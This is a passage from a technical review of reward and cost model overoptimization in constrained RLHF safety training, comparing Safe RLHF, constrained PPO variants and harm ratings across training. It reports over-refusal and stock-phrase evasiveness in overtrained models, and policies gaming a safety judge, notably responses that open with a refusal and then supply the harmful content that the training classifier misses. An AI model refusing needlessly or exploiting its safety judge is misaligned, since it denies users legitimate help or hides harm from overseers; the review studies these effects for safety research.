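*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) aims to supply the missing step with an algorithm that offers high-confidence guarantees on a policy's performance without direct knowledge of the true reward. These guarantees concern general performance rather than harm, and any such guarantee still has to assume something about how people's preferences reflect the true reward. HC-RLHF's test could also come closer to measuring real harm without new mathematics. If people rated the policy's answers to the reserved prompts, the same bound would apply to human-judged harm, and the cost model's errors would no longer affect the guarantee.

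## What have constrained training experiments found?

In theory, a limit can hold proxy cost steady while real harm changes, but experiments only partly support this. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) held two measures of text quality at chosen levels and got better text than from ordinary training. In a later test with a learned reward model, the gold score kept changing while the proxy stayed near its level. Neither experiment measured harm. Safe RLHF did constrain a harm cost, but its published training curve shows only the proxy.

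### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation, using about 35,000 examples from DailyDialog, a collection of dialogues between people. Two proxies scored each line the model wrote. METEOR compares it with the line the person wrote, by matching words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

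The gold score combined six other automatic measures. Three (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) count word sequences shared with the human line, and three reflect the variety and length of the model's output. Moskovitz and colleagues scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and gave the two groups equal weight. They chose measures that would produce overoptimization with both proxies, and they say they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether a constraint helps once overoptimization occurs, but not how common overoptimization is, and it applies to cost models only by analogy.

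The proxy point is the value of a proxy score beyond which raising it lowers the gold score. To find this point for METEOR and intent, Moskovitz and colleagues used PPO to maximize each proxy alone, without a KL penalty, using five random seeds per proxy. They then plotted the gold score against each proxy. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell.

Moskovitz and colleagues then pooled the measurements from these runs and fitted a surface that predicts the gold score from both proxies together. The highest point of the surface gives a proxy point for each proxy. The constrained runs used thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. The peak is a prediction, since no single run had reached it. The surface was also very flexible, because a degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients. Most of the data lay along the paths of only two kinds of run. Moskovitz and colleagues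 hid the regions with little data and call the procedure purely heuristic.

### Why correlated proxies move each other's proxy points

A run that optimizes one proxy usually changes the other as well. Suppose the gold score depends on two proxies x and y as

G = 10 − (x − 2)² − (y − 1)².

The gold score reaches its maximum of 10 at x = 2 and y = 1. If y stays fixed while training raises x, the score peaks at x = 2. But if the two proxies rise together, so that y = x throughout, it peaks at x = 1.5. Training on y alone also gives y = 1.5 if x rises with it. A developer who combined the two separate results would set both thresholds to 1.5, which is too low for x and too high for y, and would get a gold score of 9.5.

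In the experiment, the peak of the joint surface differed from the two separate peaks, and constrained training worked better with the joint thresholds than with the separate ones. Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between proxies strongly affects where the proxy points lie. They didn't compare pairs of proxies with different correlations, though, so the evidence is better for the practical advice to find the thresholds together than for the explanation.

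Safe RLHF also has two related scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm, which it calls cost. If a developer trained on cost alone and noted the proxy cost at which gold cost was lowest, that value would probably be wrong for a run that also optimizes helpfulness. The error would depend on how the two scores were weighted.

### Four ways to use the thresholds

Moskovitz and colleagues tried four objectives. "Closeness" in the table means a reward of −log(π/π₀), which is highest on average when the policy π is the same as the starting policy π₀.

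| Method | What training maximizes | Condition on each proxy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | minus the squared distance of each proxy from its threshold, with fixed weights | none beyond the objective itself |
| μ-PPO | closeness to the starting policy | at or above its threshold |
| All-PPO | weighted sum of the proxies | at or below its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | closeness to the starting policy | equal to its threshold |

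The last three methods learn their weights during training, as Safe RLHF does. In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the policy in effect trains on

(2 − w₁ − w₂) · closeness + w₁ · METEOR + w₂ · intent,

where w₁ and w₂ come from the Lagrange multipliers. In μ-PPO each weight lies between 0 and 1 and rises when its proxy is too low. In ξ-PPO the weights can go down to −1, so training pushes a proxy back down after it overshoots.

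Safe RLHF requires the proxy cost to be at most some value. This corresponds to the condition in μ-PPO, because a lower cost is better, just as a higher reward is. Nothing stops the cost from going far below the limit. Using proxy points would also require a minimum, set at the lowest proxy cost that still reflects real safety.

Such a floor would be awkward to enforce, because if average proxy cost fell below it, the ξ-PPO rule would start to reward responses that the cost model scores as more harmful. Staying close to the starting policy is also a worse goal for safety training than for dialogue, because the starting policy may itself be harmful. On the evaluation prompts for Safe RLHF, the unified cost model scored about half of the starting model's responses above zero and about half below.

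### Results on the held-out text measures

Moskovitz and colleagues ran each method for 128,000 steps with five seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The paper plots the scores as curves on a scale from about 0.58 to 0.70, so the differences between methods are modest. To make the comparison fair, ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT each used the best fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number of runs it took to find the proxy points.

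The constraints mostly worked as intended. ξ-PPO settled near both thresholds, and All-PPO stayed below them. μ-PPO reached both but kept raising the intent score past its proxy point, which a one-sided condition allows. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that this overshoot is why μ-PPO performed slightly worse than ξ-PPO.

They also moved the thresholds for ξ-PPO by 10% in each direction, which is about 0.05 for intent and 0.02 for METEOR. With lower thresholds, the gold score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, the policy moved further from its starting point as training pushed the proxies beyond their useful range, which hurt the gold score. An error of this size is easy to make, especially when the threshold is estimated from a fitted surface.

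In training runs three times as long, with three seeds, ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO. PPO's fixed weights had been the best for 128,000 steps, but the best weights change once a proxy becomes misleading. A learned weight can adapt to the longer run because it changes with the current score.

All-PPO did worse than the other two methods with learned weights. In one example run, its multipliers and scores swung widely. Even in favourable conditions, alternately updating the policy and the multipliers can guarantee only that their averages over training settle. The last policy may still be oscillating, and a plot averaged over several seeds can hide this. Safe RLHF alternates in the same way, so a saved checkpoint may fall on either side of the limit even if the average over training meets it.

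### Searching for thresholds within one run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also used the Nelder–Mead method to search for the thresholds during training. For two proxies, the method keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair in turn, and the result is then scored on the gold measures.

The search replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs for intent and METEOR are (0.44, 0.18), (0.46, 0.20) and (0.42, 0.20), and the third has the lowest gold score. The midpoint of the first two is (0.45, 0.19), so the next pair is (0.48, 0.18). If that pair scores very well, the search tries one further along the same line, and if it scores badly, one closer in.

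Random starting pairs of METEOR and intent targets were often impossible to meet, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, so Moskovitz and colleagues started the search near the untrained policy's scores. They allowed each pair at most an eighth of the run. If the search returned to within 5% of an earlier pair, they reused that pair's gold score.

A search run of 256,000 steps reached a strong gold score. If every preliminary run lasted its full 128,000 steps, the original approach took about 1.4 million steps, so the search needed less than a fifth as many. One search run stopped at a local peak of the fitted surface, while others found the global peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so it was fairly likely that one of the first three threshold pairs was already good.

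With a harm score, gold evaluation may be a bigger burden than training time, because every candidate needs a new one. Automatic text measures take almost no effort to run, but human raters would have to make a fresh batch of judgements each time. Those judgements would also have to be precise enough to show which of two similar policies is less harmful, or the search could move in the wrong direction.

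### A learned reward held at its threshold

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ξ-PPO with a learned reward model as the proxy. This setup is closer to training against a cost model, although the reward model scored general quality rather than harm. ξ-PPO served as a baseline for the paper's own method, BSPO, which discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

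Their gold model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences between responses. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. The policy was Alpaca-7B, which was also the starting point for Safe RLHF.

Dai, Chen and colleagues found the proxy point by training several times with PPO and no KL penalty, noting the proxy reward at which the gold reward began to fall, and keeping the most conservative value. They then trained the constrained model to stay as close as possible to Alpaca-7B while holding the average proxy reward at that value. They clipped the multiplier to between −1 and 1 instead of using the original method's smooth function, which reacted too slowly for their small number of updates.

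In experiments by Dai, Chen and colleagues, the constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward "continues to change". They conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold for overoptimization. They present the gold scores only as training curves for each proxy size, and do not state how far the gold reward moved or whether it always fell. Response length varied unpredictably under constrained PPO, another sign that the policy was still changing. Constrained PPO was the least stable of the methods they compared.

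In theory, this should not happen once training has converged. With one reward and one threshold, the policy closest to the start is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( μ · r(x, y) ),

with μ chosen so that the average reward meets the threshold. This policy has one fixed gold score. If the gold score keeps moving, training has either not settled or is moving between policies with the same average reward. One policy might give every response a proxy reward of 2, for example, while another gives half of them 6 and the other half −2. Dai, Chen and colleagues also point to the instability of Lagrangian training.

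The threshold may not carry over from one kind of training run to another. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but left the gold score unchanged. The same proxy score can therefore go with different gold scores, depending on how the model was trained. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured the threshold in runs without a penalty, then applied it in a run whose main goal was to keep the model close to its starting point.

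A third possible reason is that the proxy becomes less accurate as responses become less like the reward model's training data. In three ordinary PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the response contained only tokens that were plausible given that data. It agreed on 58% to 62% for other responses, which made up a growing share during training. A constraint on the average reward does not limit that share.

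This test does not overturn the earlier result, because Dai, Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, changed some details of ξ-PPO and constrained one proxy instead of two. The two tests also used different kinds of proxy. METEOR compares a response with a line that a person wrote, so it has a fixed reference however strange the response becomes. A learned reward model has to extrapolate when responses become strange. A cost model does too, so the later test is the closer analogy for safety.

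The result suggests that in Safe RLHF, a limit of −3 could correspond to an acceptable gold cost at one checkpoint but not at the next, even if average proxy cost stayed the same. Safe RLHF has an additional source of drift because it maximizes helpfulness instead of closeness to the starting policy. In the previous section's example with normal distributions, more weight on helpfulness raised harm at a fixed proxy cost even when training reached the ideal policy. Gold checks therefore have to continue after the policy meets its limit.

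### The multiplier in the first round of Safe RLHF

The Safe RLHF paper (Dai et al.) plots the multiplier λ and the moving average of proxy cost over about 300 steps of the first training round. The λ axis runs from 0 to 6, and the cost axis runs from +2 down to −6, with the limit at 0. The paper describes the controller as working as intended, with λ shrinking when the policy satisfies the limit.

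The update rule explains how quickly λ can respond. For small steps, it is nearly the same as

1/λ(new) = 1/λ(old) − α · (average cost − limit).

The multiplier therefore depends on the running total of past excess cost. With α = 0.01, λ rises from 1 to 6 when the excess adds up to about 83 points, for example after 50 steps that average 1.7 points over the limit. It falls back to 1 when later steps add up to the same number of points below the limit. To fall from 1 to 0.1, it needs a total of 900 points below the limit, for example 225 steps at 4 points below.

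λ also recovers slowly once it is small. If it had dropped to 0.1 and the average cost then rose to 2 points above the limit, λ would need about 450 steps to return to 1, which is longer than the plotted round. The later rounds used α = 0.04, which cuts this to about 110 steps. So after a long period under the limit, training can barely penalize a rise in harm for a while, even when the cost model detects it.

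The cost model used for training produced the cost curve, and λ is calculated from that curve, so neither line is an independent check on real harm. Dai and colleagues say that a smaller λ avoids "over-optimization", by which they mean pursuing harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. They use the term in Gao and colleagues' sense only when they explain how they chose checkpoints. The trace shows the balance between two learned scores. Measuring the gap between learned and real harm would require a gold cost for the same 300 steps.

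### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with training on R − νC, where ν was fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did less well than the moving multiplier.

The measure of success was two win rates against Alpaca-7B, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The paper doesn't name the judge for these win rates, but its other pairwise comparisons used GPT-4 and human evaluators, so the judge was probably one or both of these. If so, the result does not depend only on the training scores.

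If so, the results at high weights would be some evidence against a reversal. As training gave the cost model more weight, it increasingly favoured harmlessness over helpfulness, and Dai and colleagues report no weight at which judged harmlessness got worse. But widespread refusals could produce the same pattern.

Checkpoint selection also limits what we can learn from the win rates. Dai and colleagues screened checkpoints for overoptimization under every method, including the fixed weights. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it removes the late checkpoints where a reversal would be easiest to see.

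The fixed weights may also have changed more than the balance between helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF divides its combined loss by 1 + λ, but the fixed-weight formula does not. If the KL penalty kept its usual strength, a weight of 100 made the harm score a hundred times as important relative to both helpfulness and that penalty. The policies trained with extreme weights would then also have been optimized harder. Moskovitz and colleagues note that even fixing the weights at the multipliers' best values would not necessarily lead to the constrained solution, so a gap between fixed and moving weights does not by itself show that the fixed weights were badly chosen.

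In a separate test, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier. This improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did, as measured by the same kind of win rate. So the result depended on the form of the cost as well as its weight, even though both versions were meant to measure safety.

### Do other harm judges rank the policies alike?

One partial check on the harm score used in training is whether a different harm judge ranks the resulting policies the same way. Three of the constrained methods discussed so far allow this comparison.

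| Comparison | Training cost | Different harm measure | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF after three rounds against Alpaca-7B | a new 7-billion-parameter cost model in each round | pairwise judgements by GPT-4 and by people | yes |
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | a cost model trained on harmlessness rankings | GPT-4o-mini on 100 prompts | probably: 46 wins, 29 losses and 25 ties for HC-RLHF |
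| Best-of-n at three values of λ, by Chittepu and colleagues | a cost model trained on BeaverTails | GPT-4o-mini ratings from 1 to 10 | unclear: the ratings barely changed with λ |

The first row provides the strongest evidence because it includes human evaluations. The final Safe RLHF model scored 268 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on harmlessness when GPT-4 judged the responses, and 238 points higher when people did. By the standard Elo formula, these leads correspond to winning about 82% and 80% of comparisons.

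However, GPT-4 was told to consider helpfulness as well as harm. It was instructed to give a higher grade to responses that followed the user's instructions and were harmless, and was told that a response which already met the safety criteria should try to offer more helpful information. A model could therefore have gained points for harmlessness by becoming more helpful without becoming any safer. This objection applies less to the human result, because annotators were asked to treat the two qualities separately.

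In the second row, HC-RLHF also did better on the learned cost, but GPT-4o-mini's preference for it is only borderline. The method in the third row chooses among finished responses and doesn't change the policy. Its flat ratings could mean that the lower costs brought little real safety or, as Chittepu and colleagues concluded, that GPT-4o-mini was a poor judge of harm.

Agreement on a ranking is also a lenient test, because two measures can rank policies the same way and still disagree about whether those policies are harmful. Suppose positive scores mean harmful and negative scores mean safe. One policy has a proxy harm score of −1 and a gold harm score of 2, and another has a proxy score of −4 and a gold score of 1. Both measures rank the second policy as safer, but the average response from either policy is harmful by the gold measure and safe by the proxy. The test is especially easy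 to pass in the Safe RLHF comparison, which is between a model without safety training and one with three rounds of it.

A stricter test would compare policies with the same average proxy cost, such as successive checkpoints held at the same cost limit. If the cost model measured harm well, an independent judge would find these policies about equally harmful. None of the three comparisons did this, although it would require only saved checkpoints and a second judge.

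## What do harm ratings taken during training show?

Five projects published between 2022 and 2026 compared judgements of harm with the progress of training. None gives a clear case of people finding a model's responses more harmful while its learned harm score kept improving. Models trained too hard for harmlessness mostly refused more or fell back on stock phrases. The lack of a clear case is only limited reassurance, because people rarely judged harm at successive checkpoints, and when they did, their instructions also told them to mark down evasive answers. The most detailed series of ratings, from 2026, comes from automated judges. By their ratings, total harm fell in almost every run, but in a few runs the judge used for training missed a growing amount of harm.

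### One dataset split in two

In the oldest of these projects, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers compared model replies in two separate tasks. In one, they asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic calls a reward model fitted to such comparisons a preference model. Higher scores are better, so a harmlessness score is a harm score with the sign reversed.

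To see when a policy starts to exploit its preference model, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and fitted one preference model to each half. They trained the policy against the "train" model only and scored its answers with the "test" model during training. They repeated this with seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored every policy with test models of all seven sizes. In one experiment all policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model, and in the other each trained against a preference model of its own size.

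The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. The comparisons covered helpfulness as well as harm, so the scores mix the two, and the gap between them does not show that harm increased.

Bai and colleagues say that the experiments are not conclusive, because the two preference models may share errors. Both models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the scores probably diverged from real harm earlier than the test model could detect.

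They also conclude that larger preference models are more robust, partly because larger test models separated the policies more sharply after 200,000 samples. This evidence is weak because they had matched only the preference models' average scores, and a larger model may simply spread its scores more widely. Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence. Policies trained against small preference models eventually did poorly by the 52-billion-parameter model's scores, while policies of the same sizes trained against the large model did not show this problem to the same degree.

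### A straight line that proves little

Bai and colleagues noticed that the preference-model score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL distance for much of training. If the score has risen by 1 point at 4 nats, it should have risen by 2 points at 16 nats and by 3 at 36. Their explanation is that the score and the square root of the KL distance both grow in proportion to a small policy change, as long as the starting policy is not at a peak or trough of the score. Policies of different sizes trained against the same preference model had roughly parallel lines.

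The explanation uses only the size of the change and the smoothness of the score, so it would apply equally to a score full of errors. A straight line therefore doesn't show that responses are still getting better. The KL penalty also did little to constrain the policies. It subtracted 0.001 points per nat, and the distance usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely reached 0.1 points.

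Crowdworkers also compared snapshots of Anthropic's later models, but the published ratings by snapshot cover only helpfulness. The preference model predicted considerably larger gains than the crowdworkers found. Bai and colleagues had based those predictions on replies to held-out prompts from the preference model's dataset. When they used the model to score the crowdworkers' own conversations instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Some apparent exploitation can therefore arise because the preference model and the crowdworkers rated different conversations, and the same could happen when researchers compare a harm score with human ratings.

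### Two harm measures that disagree

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published later in 2022, measured harm in two ways as 52-billion-parameter models went through reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared models from different stages of training, and their choices gave each checkpoint an Elo rating for harmlessness. A language model also predicted a harm score from 0 to 4. It had learned from conversations in which workers tried to get something harmful out of a model and then rated their own success on that scale. Nobody rated the checkpoints themselves from 0 to 4.

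| What training rewarded | Crowdworkers' harmlessness rating | Predicted harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | falls late in training | rises |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, both from human labels | falls late in training | falls |
| Helpfulness from human labels, harmlessness from a language model's labels | ends well above the other two | falls |

The helpfulness-only run is a real example of the λ = 0 baseline, in which training doesn't penalize harm. Scores on both measures got worse, probably because the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests such as how to make anthrax. The run shows that both measures can detect a rise in harm. It doesn't show overoptimization of a harm score, because training didn't use one.

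The run trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness looks more like such a case. Its preference model rewarded harmlessness, and the predicted harm score fell over the run, but crowdworkers rated the later checkpoints as less harmless. *Constitutional AI* attributes these ratings to the model becoming increasingly evasive. The crowdworkers had instructions to choose the more nuanced and open response when two were about equally harmless, so a bare "I can't answer that" lost to a refusal with reasons.

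If that is right, the workers who labelled the preference model's training data followed different instructions from the new raters. The earlier workers had chosen by harm alone, which favoured evasive answers. The policy's ratings from the new raters could have fallen even if it had learned exactly what the older labels favoured. The cause would then be a mismatch between the labels and what the developers wanted, not an error in how the preference model had learned the labels.

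*Constitutional AI* presents this only as a suspicion, and the predicted harm score does not strongly support it. The score covers 64 hand-picked prompts, and the predictor may rate almost any refusal as safe. People could have settled the question by labeling each checkpoint's responses as either harmful or not harmful.

A larger automated judge would not necessarily have measured harm more accurately. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) trained preference models of 6.4 to 175 billion parameters to penalize traits such as a stated desire for power. As the larger models learned to recognize these traits, they became less accurate on 500 ordinary harm comparisons on which four crowdworkers had all agreed.

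### Llama 2 from version to version

Meta trained the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The safety score was used as the reward on prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to draw unsafe answers. On other prompts, the helpfulness score was used unless the safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 55% of the unsafe responses scored below 0.15, and 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe. If the 55% rate held in training, 45 of every 100 unsafe answers to untagged prompts would have been scored on helpfulness instead of safety.

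Meta checked its reward models' scores in three ways. Three annotators rated answers to safety and helpfulness prompts on a seven-point scale, and the scores matched their ratings well overall. Meta also scored its language models with a more general reward model, trained on public preference data, to see whether the in-house scores were drifting away from human preferences. It observed no such drift, and suggests that updating the reward models between versions may have helped. Finally, it had GPT-4 compare successive versions of Llama 2 with ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. The in-house reward models put Llama 2 ahead of ChatGPT on both safety and helpfulness after the third round of RLHF. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 judged, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

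The smaller lead would be expected if the in-house models favoured policies trained against them, but it doesn't show that this bias grew with training. The lack of divergence is also limited evidence about harm, because a general reward model judges overall answer quality and could easily miss a few dangerous answers. Since Meta compared whole model versions and kept replacing the reward models, it never tested how well one fixed safety score tracks harm as a model is optimized harder against it.

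### Four harm rates from Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF reports the largest fall in harm as judged by people. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses to a fixed set of evaluation prompts as safe or unsafe. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses 53.08% of the time. After three rounds of training, which produced the models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3, the rate was 2.45%.

Each round began with people labelling responses from the current model, so the training labels give a rough idea of what happened in between. The shares in the table come from Dai and colleagues' counts of safe and unsafe responses in the labelled pairs, which count a response once for each pair it appears in.

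| Round | Model that wrote the responses | Share of responses labelled unsafe | New cost model's ranking accuracy | New cost model's safety-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpaca-7B | 51% | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | Beaver-v1 | 30% | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | Beaver-v2 | 11% | 74.17% | 85.88% |

Adding the final 2.45% gives four figures, each lower than the one before. The prompts changed between rounds, but the share of harmless prompts stayed roughly the same, so they did not dilute the later figures. The last figure comes from the evaluation prompts and is not strictly comparable with the others.

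This series is nevertheless a poor test of overoptimization. Each round trained a new cost model on new labels, so the language model was never optimized against the same cost model for more than one round. Each round lasted a few hundred training steps, and people judged only the final model. Harm could have fallen and then started to rise again within a round, and the series would still show steady progress as long as each final model was safer than the one before.

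The cost model's accuracy dropped after the first round, perhaps because the remaining harm was subtler and harder to classify. Accuracy also depends on the mix of safe and harmful responses in the test set. If the third-round test set had the same mix as the labelled pairs, a model that called every response safe would have been right 89% of the time, compared with 85.88% for the actual cost model.

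### Can a cost model see a 2% harm rate?

Dai and colleagues used the unified cost model to compare the four models quickly. It labels 85.83% of its test responses correctly, which is good enough to see progress at the start of training, when half the responses are harmful, but much less useful at the end.

If the model is wrong equally often about safe and unsafe responses, and 2.45% of responses are harmful, it correctly flags 2.1% of all responses and wrongly flags another 13.8%, for a measured rate of 15.9%. Only about one in eight flagged responses is harmful. If the harm rate doubles to 4.9%, the measured rate rises by less than two percentage points, to 17.7%.

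A large enough sample could detect a change of that size if the error rates stayed constant, but they change as the policy's responses change during training. If the cost model began misclassifying 16% of safe responses instead of 14%, the share of responses it flags would rise by about as much as if harm had doubled. One type of error may well be more common than the other, and a policy that gives many plain refusals may be easier to classify than the test data. Even so, the unified cost model can't reliably show whether harm near 2% is rising or falling.

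Annotators raised far fewer false alarms on Beaver-v3 than their general error rate suggests, probably because most of its answers were plainly safe. An error rate of 10% on safety labels would explain how often annotators agreed in the BeaverTails data. At that rate, they would flag at least 10% of responses even from a perfectly safe model, but they flagged only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They may still have missed some harmful responses, in which case the true rate of harm is higher.

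### Harm by training step in 2026

Comparisons of finished models can rank training methods but don't show how harm changed during training. For example, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge which of two finished models gave the less harmful answer to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most variants of the paper's method, RAD, beat ordinary Safe RLHF. The paper did not use HarmBench for training or model selection, so this was an independent test of the final models, but a model could have won even if it had been less harmful earlier in training.

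Lee and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench at three points in each training run. The table gives the share of 300 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully, as judged by HarmBench's own classifier. Before training, the share was 28.7%. The two runs for each reward differ only in their random seed.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
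| Jev's probability of safety, run 1 | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Jev's probability of safety, run 2 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 1 | 30.7% | 23.0% | 16.3% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 2 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard's probability of safety, run 1 | 38.3% | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| WildGuard's probability of safety, run 2 | 14.0% | 9.7% | 6.3% |

In the second run on Jev's probability, successful requests rose from 4 to 46 between steps 200 and 300. At the end of the run, the main reference judge, Qwen3Guard, rated at most 3.7% of responses to the harmful training prompts as clearly harmful. So harm seems to have returned on new prompts while responses to the training prompts still looked safe. This could be overfitting to the training prompts or exploitation of Jev, and Jev's scores for the HarmBench answers would help distinguish the two. The rise could also be due to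 an unlucky checkpoint. Lee and colleagues warn that checkpoints from one run often differ more than the rewards do at a single checkpoint.

Averages over many steps are steadier. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in 23 runs. The harm rate on harmful prompts, as labeled by Qwen3Guard, fell in 22 of them and rose from 11.1% to 14.3% in the other. In that run, Jev passed its uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini, and safety collapsed temporarily midway through training. At step 100, 51% of the HarmBench requests succeeded, compared with 2.7% at step 200. Lee and colleagues leave the cause of such collapses open.

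Stronger optimization did not make harm rise again either. Two runs that optimized Jev's probability with a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate ended at a median KL divergence of 0.06 per token. Qwen3Guard classified 5.9% of their later responses to harmful prompts as harmful. Three runs with a weaker penalty ended at 0.27 to 0.40 per token, and their harm rates were 2.5% to 4.0%. If there is a point past which optimizing this reward increases harm, these runs did not reach it.

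Harmful responses that the training judge confidently rated safe did become more common in some runs. With Jev's yes/no verdict as the reward, they rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses to harmful prompts in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other, by Qwen3Guard's labels. Labels from the second reference judge, gpt-oss, also showed an increase in both runs. Nobody checked these runs by hand, but in the human audit of two other runs, the reference judges had overstated this kind of harm seven- to nine-fold. If they did so here, the real increase was about 0.2 percentage points.

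The runs against WildGuard are more worrying because the responses show what happened. In the first run, harm fell from 8.8% to 0.4% by Qwen3Guard's labels, but the harm that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% by gpt-oss's labels. Most of the responses behind the increase open with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard flagged only 18 of 310 such responses. The murder-weapon answer from the red-teaming of Safe RLHF followed the same pattern.

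Even in this run, the overall harm rate fell from about 10% to 3% by gpt-oss's labels, as calculated from Lee and colleagues' two measures of confidently passed harm. Meanwhile, the share of harm that WildGuard confidently passed grew from a tenth to two-thirds. A proxy that misses two-thirds of the remaining harm can't do much to reduce it further. However, harm scores on StrongREJECT, a separate set of 313 harmful prompts with its own automated grader, were higher at the end of both WildGuard runs than for the untrained model.

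### Refusals and stock phrases

People who describe the effects of too much safety training mostly mention useless or odd answers. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. *Constitutional AI* reports that its overtrained models could respond too harshly to harmful requests, and that they added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of these responses. One model explained at length why no race is superior to another, then assured the user that they were valued exactly as they were. Neither paper counts these responses.

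Bai and colleagues found that, on prompts meant to provoke harm, their policy's preference scores were in the upper tail of the scores for the labelled data, where the preference model had seen few examples. On ordinary requests, the policy's scores were well within the usual range. They concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness while under-optimizing helpfulness.

This happens because refusing is a simple skill. The policy only has to recognize a risky request and reply "I can't answer that" to get close to the best possible score. Anthropic's data made the problem worse. The crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations drifted towards bad behaviour and contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and the preference model learned what to avoid but very little about what to do instead.

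It also suggests why a reversal in harm may be hard to find. A policy trained only against a harm score can score well by refusing, which really is safe, so harmful answers whose harm the score underestimates offer little advantage. They become advantageous when something else in training penalizes refusals, as the helpfulness reward does in Safe RLHF. A reversal is therefore most likely to appear in experiments that reward helpfulness strongly, but most of the series with harm judgements at successive steps come from other kinds of training.

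In Lee and colleagues' experiments, over-refusal depended heavily on the model. They measured it with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that safety-trained models tend to refuse without good reason. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.9% of them. After training on Jev's probability, it refused 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. With the same reward and the same kinds of prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 28.7% to 25.6% in one run and 15.7% in the other. Both models lost general quality, however. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original's only 23% and 34% of the time, and the trained Qwen's only 17% and 20%.

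Safe RLHF shows that a model can become less harmful without refusing more requests. Its harm rate fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while human evaluators' ratings of its helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B. A model that refused most requests would be unlikely to gain that much in helpfulness.

Whether over-refusal shows up as harm in the ratings depends on the raters' instructions. If raters pick the less harmful of two answers, a drift towards bare refusals looks like progress. The same drift lowers the harmlessness rating under the instructions in *Constitutional AI*. The rating guidance in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a multimodal version of Safe RLHF, gives a bare refusal a harmlessness score of 0 and reserves scores of 2 and 3 for answers that explain the problem thoroughly. A policy that moved from careful explanations to plain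 refusals would seem less harmless on that scale without doing any more harm. Raters who follow a training run would need to judge separately whether each response is harmful and whether it is evasive.

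## What postpones the divergence?

Larger reward models and more labels delay the turning point, but they are expensive. Researchers have also tried combining several proxies, training a proxy against a policy that exploits it, keeping the policy close to the labelled data, and collecting fresh labels during training. The experiments on these four remedies all measured general quality, so their results apply to a harm cost only by analogy. For a fifth proposal, training the cost model on safe/unsafe labels without rankings, there are human judgements of harm, but only for one fixed set of responses.

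### Several proxies instead of one

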